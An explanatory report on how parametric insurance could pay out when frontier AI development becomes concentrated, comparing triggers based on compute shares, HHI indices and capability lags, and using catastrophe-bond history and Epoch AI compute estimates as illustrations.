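# Concentration in frontier AI development as a trigger for insurance payouts

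## What it means to insure against concentration in AI development

Parametric insurance pays an agreed sum when a measured quantity meets a stated condition, regardless of how much the policyholder lost. Most such contracts cover weather and earthquakes. For example, a coastal hotel is paid when the wind at a named weather station exceeds a set speed. In principle, the quantity could be anything an outsider can check, including the degree to which a few organisations dominate frontier AI development, the training of AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A government, a group of businesses or a public fund would pay a premium and collect if a published measure of concentration passed an agreed threshold.

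Harm from concentration would be very hard to prove. If three AI companies came to dominate the field and a country's tax receipts then shrank, no claims adjuster could say how much of the shortfall the dominance caused. Tying insurance payouts to a measure of concentration published every quarter avoids that problem, but people could still dispute whether the measure has much to do with the harm.

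### How a parametric contract works

Ordinary insurance, which insurers call indemnity insurance, reimburses a proven loss. *Parametric Coverage* (Collins, 2026), a briefing for a US insurers' association, compares it with parametric insurance. Under an indemnity policy, the customer chooses which perils to cover, the deductible and the limit, and pays a premium. After a loss, an adjuster examines the claim, and the insurer pays according to what the customer lost.

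In a parametric policy, the insurer and the policyholder agree in advance on what to measure, a threshold, and the sum due if the measurement passes it. The condition for payment is called the trigger. After an event, an independent party (the calculation agent, in bond contracts) determines whether the measurement met the trigger, and if it did, the insurer pays the agreed sum. The payout can be fixed or can rise with the measurement. *Parametric Insurance* (Rabinowitz, 2026) gives the example of $50,000 for every millimetre of rain above a set level.

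In 1999, for example, the operator of Tokyo Disneyland, Oriental Land, wanted to be sure it could service the debt it had taken on to build the park. An earthquake near Tokyo would probably keep visitors away even if the park was undamaged, but ordinary business-interruption cover usually applies only when there is physical damage (Punter, 2022, *A Celebration of 25 years of Insurance-Linked Securitisation through 25 Landmark Deals*). The company therefore used a catastrophe bond, in which investors take the insurer's place. Investors put up the money at the start, a company created for the purpose holds it, and they lose some or all of it to the insured party if an event meets the trigger. In return they receive interest, funded partly by the insured party's premium.

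The holding company here was Concentric Ltd., and Goldman Sachs arranged the sale of $100 million of its notes. According to Artemis' *Concentric Ltd*, an entry in a directory of such deals, the trigger rested on three concentric bands around the park. The middle point, Punter adds, was the Cinderella fountain. The Japan Meteorological Agency supplied the magnitude, and the job of turning it into a payout probably fell to EQECAT, a risk-modelling firm that Artemis lists under a joint heading for modellers and calculation agents. The further away the earthquake, the stronger it had to be:

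| Magnitude (Japanese scale) | Inner circle | Middle circle | Outer circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 25% | nothing | nothing |
| 7.0 | 62.5% | nothing | nothing |
| 7.1 | 70% | 25% | nothing |
| 7.4 | 92.5% | 62.5% | nothing |
| 7.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 25% |
| 7.9 and above | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A magnitude 7.4 earthquake in the middle circle would therefore have triggered a payout of $62.5 million, without anyone needing to measure the drop in visitors. The contract also required the earthquake to start no more than 101 kilometres underground.

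Punter also reports a modelled expected loss of 0.413 per cent and a coupon of 3.1 per cent, so investors earned about seven and a half times their expected loss. That is a large margin for a peril with a long scientific record. Anyone pricing cover on AI concentration would have only a few years of data, from an industry that keeps changing, and would presumably ask for a larger margin.

In October 2000, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck western Japan. The rating agency Standard & Poor's confirmed that the Disneyland notes were unaffected, since their payout depended on location and magnitude (Insurance Journal, 2000). No qualifying earthquake occurred during the bond's five years. Oriental Land had paid down most of its debt by the time the notes matured in May 2004, and did not renew them.

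After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, the park closed from 12 March until 15 April, although it had suffered no direct damage. The problem was electricity. The regional utility had lost generating capacity, and the government told large users to cut their consumption by a quarter. Punter points out that a renewed bond would have paid nothing, because the stricken power plant lay well outside the outermost circle. Yet Oriental Land had set out to insure against interruptions without damage. Basis risk is the risk of such a mismatch between the trigger and the loss, and it includes the opposite case, in which a parametric contract pays somebody who has lost nothing.

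Buyers accept basis risk because payouts that depend on proven losses can be slow. Punter's history includes Avalon Re, a 2005 bond that covered liability claims against energy companies and paid on proven losses. After a steam pipe exploded in New York in July 2007, the insurer first reserved $65 million for the claim, which settled at $17.1 million after some litigation. Some investors waited well past the planned maturity date of June 2008 to learn how much of their money they would get back. Claims over harm from AI would probably resemble that dispute more than a claim for a storm-damaged roof, which is one reason to tie payouts to a number instead.

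The number that triggers a payout can be a social statistic rather than a measurement of nature. In 2003 Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, issued a bond called Vita Capital (described in Woo, 2004, *A Catastrophe Bond Niche*). Investors stood to lose money if an index of deaths in five countries rose 30 per cent above the expected level before the end of 2006. Swiss Re weighted the index by country, age and sex to match its own life-insurance business, so that the index would roughly track its losses. A market share is also a social statistic, and in that respect it is closer to the Vita Capital trigger than to the Disneyland bond's. The insurance lawyer Sullivan mentions policies that pay a hotel when its bookings fall below a threshold, for whatever reason. He says a trigger should be objective, transparent, consistent and open to independent checking, and should relate directly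 to the risk the buyer fears.

Since January 2025, New York's insurance statute, as Rabinowitz quotes it, has defined parametric insurance as cover against weather-related events (its list includes earthquakes) that a state or federal agency measures and reports. AI concentration clearly falls outside that definition. The state's general definition of an insurance contract is wider, but it requires an event substantially beyond either party's control and a beneficiary whom the event would hurt. A contract without such a beneficiary resembles a bet or what US federal law calls a swap, a payment that depends on an event with financial consequences. Collins notes that insurers may ask for some proof of loss to keep a policy from being regulated as a derivative. A buyer of concentration cover in the United States might therefore still have to show that it had lost something, though not necessarily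 how much.

### Two losses under one word

People who worry about concentration in AI fear at least two different harms, and an insurance contract designed for one may be useless for the other.

One risk of concentration is that many users suffer losses at the same time. A bank, a hospital and a software company may all run on the same provider's model. If the provider has an outage, or ships an update that makes the model worse at some task, all of them can be affected at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this foundation model concentration, after the general-purpose models on which other products run. It undermines insurance, which relies on paying the few customers who have a bad year out of the premiums of the many who do not. That works only if customers' losses are largely independent. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI-related threats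 with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using what insurers state publicly, and found no product that covers simultaneous claims across a whole portfolio.

The buyers of this cover would be businesses that depend on a provider, and the insurers of those businesses, who would like to pass their accumulated risk on to someone with more capital. The possible carriers that Leung and colleagues consider are pools of reinsurers, captives (insurers owned by their policyholders), bond investors and, for the largest losses, a government.

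The other misfortune to insure against is the concentration of wealth or power in a few hands. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines the extreme case as one in which AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people, and the resulting order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. In the economic form, automation displaces income from labour on a large scale, a small number of developers capture most of the value, or one country's economy far outgrows all the others. The political form comes about through coups, mass surveillance and corporate capture of governing bodies. Insurance can help with the economic form, since money can replace income, but it is much less clear how a payout would help people who have lost their say in government. By the time the extreme case has arrived,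 the party that owes the money may also be strong enough to ignore the contract, so any cover would have to pay out well before that point.

States are the most likely buyers, especially those with no frontier developer of their own to tax. Governments have bought parametric cover together before. Sixteen Caribbean governments joined a pool, the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility, after Hurricane Ivan in 2004 left the region's governments short of cash for basic services. By 2022, Sullivan reports, the pool had made 54 payments totalling $245 million. Individual citizens could hardly buy such cover themselves, but a public fund could hold a contract for them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, as Futurism reported. Such a fund is an investment rather than insurance, because its returns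 depend on how well its companies do, regardless of how many there are, but it could also be the policyholder.

Finding a seller for this insurance is harder. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses two options for insuring AI catastrophes in general: a mutual through which frontier developers would insure each other, like the one that serves the US nuclear power industry, and catastrophe bonds. A mutual makes sense for accidents but less so for concentration, because there would be fewer members as the industry concentrated, and those remaining would owe the payout.

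Perhaps the surviving developers should owe the payout instead. Punter describes insurance futures that the Chicago Board of Trade launched in 1992 and withdrew at the end of 1999 for lack of trading. He explains that insurance has no natural counterparty. When the price of wheat rises, farmers gain what bakers lose, so each side has a reason to trade with the other, whereas nobody gains when insured losses rise. Concentration of wealth is an exception, because the developer that pulls ahead gains from it. That developer would owe money exactly when it could best afford to pay. But it would also have the most influence over the measure that triggers the payout, which is hard to reconcile with New York's requirement that the event be beyond the parties' control.

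The two losses also differ in timing. An outage starts on a specific date and often ends, while market shares drift for years. A contract based on market share therefore needs rules that an earthquake bond does not, such as how long the share must stay above the threshold and whether the payout must be returned if the share falls back below it.

### Measuring concentration

The usual measures of concentration start from a list of shares that add up to 100 per cent. The simplest is the largest share alone. The next simplest is the combined share of the top few, such as the top three, which economists call a concentration ratio. Both are easy to understand but leave out everyone further down the list.

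The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, uses the whole list. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The HHI is near 0 when a market has very many small participants and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring the shares gives large participants extra weight. A share of 40% contributes 1,600 points, while four shares of 10% contribute 400 in total. Because a figure like 3,000 is hard to interpret, it helps to divide 10,000 by the HHI. This gives the effective number, which is the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same index.

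If four developers have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, and the effective number of developers is 3.3. If the two largest merge, the shares become 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The HHI rises to 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400, and the effective number falls to 1.9.

| Measure | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | 4 | 3 |
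| Largest share | 40% | 70% |
| Combined share of the top two | 70% | 90% |
| Combined share of the top three | 90% | 100% |
| HHI | 3,000 | 5,400 |
| Effective number | 3.3 | 1.9 |

A merger of firms with shares a and b always raises the HHI by 2ab, so the increase here should be 2 × 40 × 30 = 2,400. The choice of measure matters to a contract. In the table, the merger almost doubles the HHI but reduces the number of developers by only a quarter, and it barely changes the top-three share, which was already near its maximum. Very different markets can also have the same HHI. One developer with 55 per cent of the market and many tiny rivals gives an HHI of about 3,000, the same as the four developers before the merger, though few people would call the two situations equally worrying.

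A contract must also specify what the market shares measure. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the HHI for each layer of the AI supply chain, with values as of July 2026. The index was 1,149 for frontier model use on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many providers. That is equivalent to about nine providers with equal shares. Based on the number of frontier models each developer released in 2025, the index was about 490, equivalent to about twenty equal developers. When Akimitsu grouped the models by their makers' country, the provisional figure for 2026 was 5,539, equivalent to fewer than two equal countries. All three measures fairly describe who makes or supplies frontier models, but a contract that pays above 3,000 would have paid only on the country measure.

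The best-known threshold on the HHI scale is 1,800, above which a market counts as highly concentrated under *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, though the companies may try to rebut the presumption with evidence. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the year's third quarter, still treats the 2023 guidelines as current.

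The 1,800 threshold is official and well known in the field, but the agencies set it to screen mergers, and it is too low for an insurance trigger. Five equal competitors already score 2,000, and the four developers in the example were far above 1,800 before any merger, so an insurer using that trigger for their market would have owed money on the contract's first day. The agencies have also changed the threshold. They used 1,800 from 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023. If a contract paid whenever a market was "highly concentrated" under the guidelines, its trigger would have changed twice without the parties agreeing to a new one. The parties would need to write their own figure into the contract and choose it for a reason connected to the loss.

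### How far the idea has got

Insurance against concentration in AI development remains an idea. Two web searches and one search of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no contract or published scheme that pays out based on how concentrated AI development is. The searches did not cover news archives, and a private contract could exist without any public record.

Several published proposals come close to insuring against concentration in AI development. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* would have AI developers issue catastrophe bonds, but these would be triggered by a defined catastrophe, not a market share. Leung and colleagues think that no AI catastrophe bonds have formed because the market has no accepted parametric trigger for them. A scheme proposed on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) uses figures that could also help measure concentration. If one AI firm caused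 more damage than it could pay for, the other firms in the scheme would cover the excess, each in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from inputs such as its computing power and AI revenue. But the scheme uses these figures only to divide a loss that has already occurred. Using them to determine whether a payout is due at all, as a concentration trigger would require, is more demanding.

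There are four views of what the payout should depend on. The first is that it should depend on shares of computing power, because frontier models need vast numbers of AI chips and chips can be counted. The second is that insurance should pay out when too few developers remain near the frontier, or when the leader gets too far ahead. Insurers tend to start from their own exposure, and they hold the third view, that insurance should pay out when a shared AI provider fails, whatever its market share. The fourth is that payouts should depend on economic consequences rather than market structure, much as the Windfall Clause, a pledge for AI labs proposed by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, creates obligations only if a lab earns windfall profits.

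## The first view: pay on shares of computing power

Compute is the capacity of AI chips to do calculations, and a compute share is one organisation's compute divided by a stated total. The first view is that the insurance should pay when the largest share, or an HHI calculated from all the shares, passes a threshold.

Computing power is an attractive basis for a trigger because it is physical and very few companies supply the chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. An outsider can therefore estimate total compute from a few suppliers' accounts, which would be impossible for talent or ideas.

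Compute is also expensive. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect the biggest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on AI chip clusters in 2026. They value a 100-megawatt data centre, which they consider too small for frontier training, at roughly $10 billion over its life. Purchases of that size almost always show up in a company's accounts.

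Finally, compute comes before capability. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors estimate that a US data centre takes an average of about 24 months to get from approval to running chips. The developer then has to train a model and find customers for it, so a measure based on revenue would move much later. According to the *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, tracking the construction of large data centres gives "early, concrete signals" of how fast capacity is growing. Epoch AI does this with satellite images and permits, and by September 2026 its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Early warning matters most to buyers who fear an entrenched concentration of power, because their cover has to pay out well before the extreme case arrives.

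### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI publishes separate estimates of who owns AI chips and who uses them. It counts in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 5 million at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

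OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, own very few chips and rent almost all their compute from cloud companies, so a measure of chip ownership would miss two of the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that OpenAI was using around 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025.

Much of that range comes from the choice of total. Suppliers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but chips take time to install. Epoch puts the number running at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Its latest median estimate for OpenAI is 1.74 million, which is 8.7 per cent of the chips sold, 10.9 per cent of 16 million and 14.5 per cent of 12 million.

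A contract about frontier AI might not use the world total at all, since it includes chips that choose advertisements and recommend videos. The alternative is to divide by the leading labs' compute only. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five US developers in December 2025, the latest date it covers. They add up to 6.13 million, and OpenAI's share of that is 28 per cent:

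| Developer | H100 equivalents (median) | Share of the five labs' total | Share of 16 million worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

Measured by their shares of their combined computing power, the five labs have an HHI of about 2,220, the same as four and a half developers of equal size would have. Measured by their shares of the world total of 16 million, they contribute only about 325 points. The estimates are uncertain, especially for DeepMind and Meta, but the choice of total changes the result far more than any plausible error in them.

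The list has no Chinese labs. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says this is because its researchers know the US industry better. The omission probably does not distort OpenAI's share much. Even if a single Chinese lab used every chip that Chinese companies own, roughly a million H100 equivalents, OpenAI would still have about 24 per cent of the labs' total. Counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad would lower that share further.

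The leading labs' share of the world's compute has been rising. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if two developers with a combined 20 per cent share kept growing at OpenAI's rate, and the world's compute kept tripling each year, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. At the same rates, OpenAI's share alone would rise from 10.9 per cent to more than 45 per cent in about five years. Epoch warns that there is too little data to establish a stable trend. But an insurer who believed in the trend would expect to pay out by a predictable date, and would charge a premium close to the payout itself.

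### How renting changes the answer

Suppose four companies, A, B, C and D, own 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of all compute. A lab that owns no chips rents 30 percentage points from A and 20 from B, and the owners use the rest themselves.

| | Counted by ownership | Counted by use |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40% | 10% |
| Company B | 30% | 10% |
| Company C | 20% | 20% |
| Company D | 10% | 10% |
| The lab | 0% | 50% |
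| Largest share | 40% | 50% |
| HHI | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| Effective number | 3.3 | 3.1 |

If the contract pays when the largest share exceeds 45 per cent, it pays only if the parties count use rather than ownership. Counting use raises the HHI only from 3,000 to 3,200, because the lab's large share comes at the expense of the two largest owners. A buyer who fears one dominant lab should tie the payout to the largest share, since a contract tied to the HHI could easily fail to pay if one emerged.

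Worldwide, however, the largest owner of compute currently has a larger share than the largest user. Google owns about a quarter of all compute, while the lab that uses the most accounts for about 11 per cent.

Leases can also change the measure quickly, without any chips changing owner. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis with the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s, and part of its neighbour Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the price as $1.25 billion a month. Moving those 280,000 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures, with nothing else changed, would raise Anthropic's share of the labs' total from 19 to 24 per cent, lower SpaceXAI's from 10 to 5.5 per cent, and raise the HHI by almost 130 points. In a merger, a rise of that size would exceed the US guidelines' 100-point threshold.

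The lease also weakens the case for using compute as an early warning. Satellite images can show early on who will own compute, but they are less useful for predicting who will use it. Anyone who watched Colossus 1 being built in 2024 would have credited it to xAI, but by mid-2026 Anthropic was using it. Epoch AI's table of record-breaking data centres therefore lists owners and users separately.

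Measuring who uses the chips is closer to measuring the concentration of frontier development, which the insurance is meant to cover. Ownership would matter more to a buyer who feared that cloud companies might refuse to renew their customers' leases and keep the chips for their own labs.

Even "use" needs a definition, because cloud companies also run the labs' models for their own customers. Epoch AI includes that compute in Anthropic's total, since Anthropic pays for it and books all the revenue. Epoch excludes it from OpenAI's total, since OpenAI did not pay for the chips and, before 2026, booked only a fifth of the revenue. By Epoch's high estimate, including it would increase OpenAI's compute by about 25 per cent and raise its share of the five labs' total from 28 to 33 per cent. A contract could settle this by counting only the compute that a lab is free to switch to research.

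### Other terms to settle

The parties also have to choose whether to measure the total stock of chips or new purchases. Purchases react faster, but they are erratic. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's own line of AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. One quarter like that could push a purchase-based measure over its threshold, and a competitor's next chip could bring it back under.

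A lab's share of the world's stock of computing power is steadier than its share of a year's purchases, and in this industry it doesn't change much more slowly. The stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the compute at the end of the year was new. At that pace, a lab that began a year with 10 per cent of the stock and made 40 per cent of the year's purchases would finish with 30 per cent of the stock. A contract could reasonably base the payout on shares of the stock and use shares of purchases as advance notice.

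Another choice is whether to count every chip a lab uses or only those used for research and training. The narrower count tracks frontier development more closely and could change which lab ranks first. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference (running finished models for users), which left about 900,000 H100 equivalents for research. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind plausibly had more, on the order of a million.

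Anyone measuring Google's or Meta's share also has to separate the computing power used for frontier AI from that used to rank posts and advertisements. Epoch's median estimate is that DeepMind used 46 per cent of Google's running chips. Epoch calls its estimate of the split at Meta "vibe-sy", so an insurer is unlikely to pay out based on it.

Chips differ in power, so the contract needs a common unit. Epoch's formula is:

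H100 equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

A seventh-generation TPU can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. The formula ignores memory and the speed of connections between chips, which matter a great deal when models serve many users at once. Epoch therefore has a second index, based on how many requests a chip could handle at once when models carry out long tasks. The choice of index affects the shares. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied 50 per cent of the world's peak compute but about 73 per cent of its capacity on the second index. However, when Epoch checked the index against a real model, one of the newest Blackwell chips achieved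 only about half the predicted throughput.

Electricity and money are possible units too. In a memo to investors, OpenAI said Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, or 74 per cent of OpenAI's own 1.9. Measured in H100 equivalents, Anthropic had 68 per cent as much computing power as OpenAI. Its reported spending on cloud compute over the year was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, perhaps because much of its growth came late in the year or because it rents cheaper chips. If a contract didn't specify the unit, the parties could end up disputing which of these figures to use.

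A government might prefer to measure concentration by country. Epoch's figure of 5 per cent for China is based on where the owners have their headquarters. Shares by location can differ, because US companies also build data centres abroad. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites Epoch's estimate that more than 70 per cent of AI compute is in the United States. A 70 per cent share makes the HHI by country at least 4,900, so a contract would have to insure against a further rise. Neither measure shows which countries use the compute, since companies can rent it in other countries. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87 per cent of global exports of cloud computing.

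The contract must also say which companies count as one. After SpaceX bought Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, the two companies' teams began developing models together, and Epoch AI plans to count their compute as a single figure. The rule could also change which company ranks first. Google DeepMind alone is slightly behind OpenAI, but if the contract counted all of Google's own uses, including advertising, Google would have about 2.3 million H100 equivalents and a clear lead.

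Joint ownership is a further complication, because outside investors own part of some of the data centres that Epoch AI attributes to xAI. Epoch AI says it assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria, which is good enough for research, but a contract would need such criteria. It would also need to count each chip only once. Google rents chips to Anthropic and has agreed to rent 110,000 from SpaceX starting in October 2026. If the contract credited rented chips to both owner and renter, the shares would add up to more than 100 per cent.

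### Does more compute mean a bigger lead?

The case for basing payouts on shares of compute assumes that more compute leads to better models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tested this on 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. It used a regression to explain each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of ability, by its training compute, release period and developer. It attributed the unexplained part of each score to the individual model.

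At the frontier, compute explained most of the performance. It accounted for 77 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The training compute of the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold between those periods. Improvements in method shared by the whole field had only about the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Mertens and his co-authors conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute.

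This is good evidence that a lab needs enormous compute to reach the frontier. It is weaker evidence that the lab with the most compute will lead, because the 5,000-fold difference is between models released years apart. Labs that compete at the same time differ much less in compute. In the table of five labs, OpenAI has 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI.

The regression allows a rough estimate of how much such a gap would raise a model's score. A tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. If OpenAI put 2.8 times as much compute into a model, the log-odds would rise by 0.79 × log₁₀(2.8), or about 0.35, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to 59. But even among models from the same developer, compute efficiency differed 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles, enough to raise a score of 50 per cent to 78.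 So among labs of roughly equal size, how well a lab trains a particular model can easily matter more than how many chips it has.

The study leaves out reasoning models, which use extra compute while they work on an answer, and relies on outside estimates for the largest proprietary models. Compute was still the main driver of progress at the frontier when the researchers excluded those estimates.

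Better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of four or five each year, though its ranges run from one to ten. These gains weaken the link between a lab's compute and its lead only when the lab keeps them to itself, because an improvement that every lab adopts doesn't change their relative positions. Mertens and colleagues found that compute efficiency differed by up to 61-fold between developers, but these differences mattered mainly for smaller models.

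Some improvements also help most where compute is already plentiful. An earlier estimate put the gain from ten years of algorithmic progress at 22,000-fold, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that it could be as little as 20-fold for very small training runs, of about 10¹⁶ operations. At the scale of 2023 models, most of the measured progress came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. If future breakthroughs follow the same pattern, they will favour the labs with the most chips.

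Other evidence is harder to reconcile with a compute trigger. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models with freely downloadable weights trailed the best closed models by only about four months in early 2026. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, and the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai. Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the world's compute, though they also rent some abroad. Compute can evidently be very unequal while capabilities are only months apart.

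A large compute share does not guarantee success either. At the end of 2025, Meta's lab had nearly as much compute as Anthropic, by Epoch's median estimates. But Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies setting the pace, and says that Meta has never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model. It also says that three of the five companies able to spend billions on developing such models are getting poor results for their money. Under a contract based on compute shares, Meta would count as a strong competitor, so the contract might not pay out when only two serious developers remained.

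Another concern is chips that do no frontier research. Idle chips are probably rare now because leaving them switched off is costly. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent chips brings in nearly $200 million a month. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a shortage soon. In a glut, however, a company could hold a large share of the world's compute and have little use for it.

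Inference chips are far more numerous, since they make up about half of OpenAI's compute. They do not train the next model, but a lab can move chips it controls from inference to research, and inference revenue helps pay for more chips.

Growth in compute may not always come before commercial success. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, before it rented Colossus 1 in May. By then it had already won the customers with its models and needed more chips to serve them. In a case like that, the insurer would see compute share rise only after the lead had shown up in sales.

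## The second view: pay on the number of leading developers or the size of the lead

A contract can avoid that delay by measuring what the models can do. The second view is that the insurance should pay when too few developers can build systems nearly as capable as the best, or when one developer gets too far ahead, regardless of how much compute each holds.

If five organisations can build systems of about the same quality, a customer or a government that falls out with one can turn to another. It largely loses that option when only one organisation can build such systems, even if the other four own plenty of chips. Compute matters here only because it helps a lab build better models, and it is an imperfect guide to which lab will do so. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, gives the example of a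 2024 California bill that would have regulated models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Shortly after the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models by reasoning at length before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold yet could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics.

The small gap between open (freely downloadable) models and closed ones is further evidence of this. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert calls it surprising that the best closed models did not pull further ahead, given how much more compute their makers have. But he thinks closed models are more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. And a developer with few chips may be unable to serve a rival's customers even if its model is just as good.

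### Three ways to count

A developer's lag is the time since a rival first matched its best model. On a given date t, the calculation agent takes the developer's best public model and finds the first date, T, on which a rival had a public model that scored at least as high:

lag = t − T

The leader's lag is zero. Three measures follow from this:

Number of leading developers = the number whose lag is no more than w months

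Lead = the lag of the developer in second place

Open gap = t − the first date on which a closed model scored at least as high as today's best open model

The number of leading developers can also use scores, by counting everyone within k points of the leader. Either way, the result depends heavily on the window. Suppose five developers are 0, 1, 3, 5 and 8 months behind, and only the one five months behind makes its models downloadable. With a six-month window there are four leading developers, and with a two-month window there are two. If all the followers then slip by two months, the measures change as follows:

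| | At first | After the followers slip |
|---|---|---|
| Lags in months | 0, 1, 3, 5, 8 | 0, 3, 5, 7, 10 |
| Developers within six months | 4 | 3 |
| Developers within two months | 2 | 1 |
| Lead | 1 month | 3 months |
| Open gap | 5 months | 7 months |

A contract that paid when fewer than three developers remained would not pay in either column with the six-month window, but would owe money from the first day with the two-month window. The lead triples, the largest change of any measure, but it depends on only two companies and would stay the same if the other three dropped out.

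The open gap can change even when no developer's abilities do. If the developer five months behind stopped publishing its models and the last-placed developer started, the gap would go from five months to eight. The gap is still a useful measure for a country without a frontier developer, because that country could run an open model on its own machines if a foreign company cut it off, though the machines would have to be powerful. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. On a chart by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

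The same lead can look different when measured in months than in points. yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that a lag in months shows when the frontier was at a given level and does not measure the distance to today's leader. If the leader has just made a large advance, a lab could be three months behind on the calendar and need a year to catch up.

### Where the developers stand

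Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI. It also led the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, with 65 points. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index only at its maximum setting, and that at a lower setting the top models tie at 62. Its lead is therefore three points or zero depending on the setting, so a contract would have to specify which setting to use, perhaps with a limit on the cost per task.

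Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts OpenAI, Google and Meta further down the same index but ahead of the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47. A window of 18 points from the top score would therefore include at least five developers. A three-point window would include Anthropic and any rivals that reached 62. Meta's position is a reason to measure capability, since testing its latest model can show whether its large stock of chips has produced a capable model.

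*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures lags in time using another Artificial Analysis index, which keeps the same tests from year to year. On 3 December, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. If OpenAI, Google and Meta are also ahead of Moonshot on this index, at least six developers were within six months of the leader.

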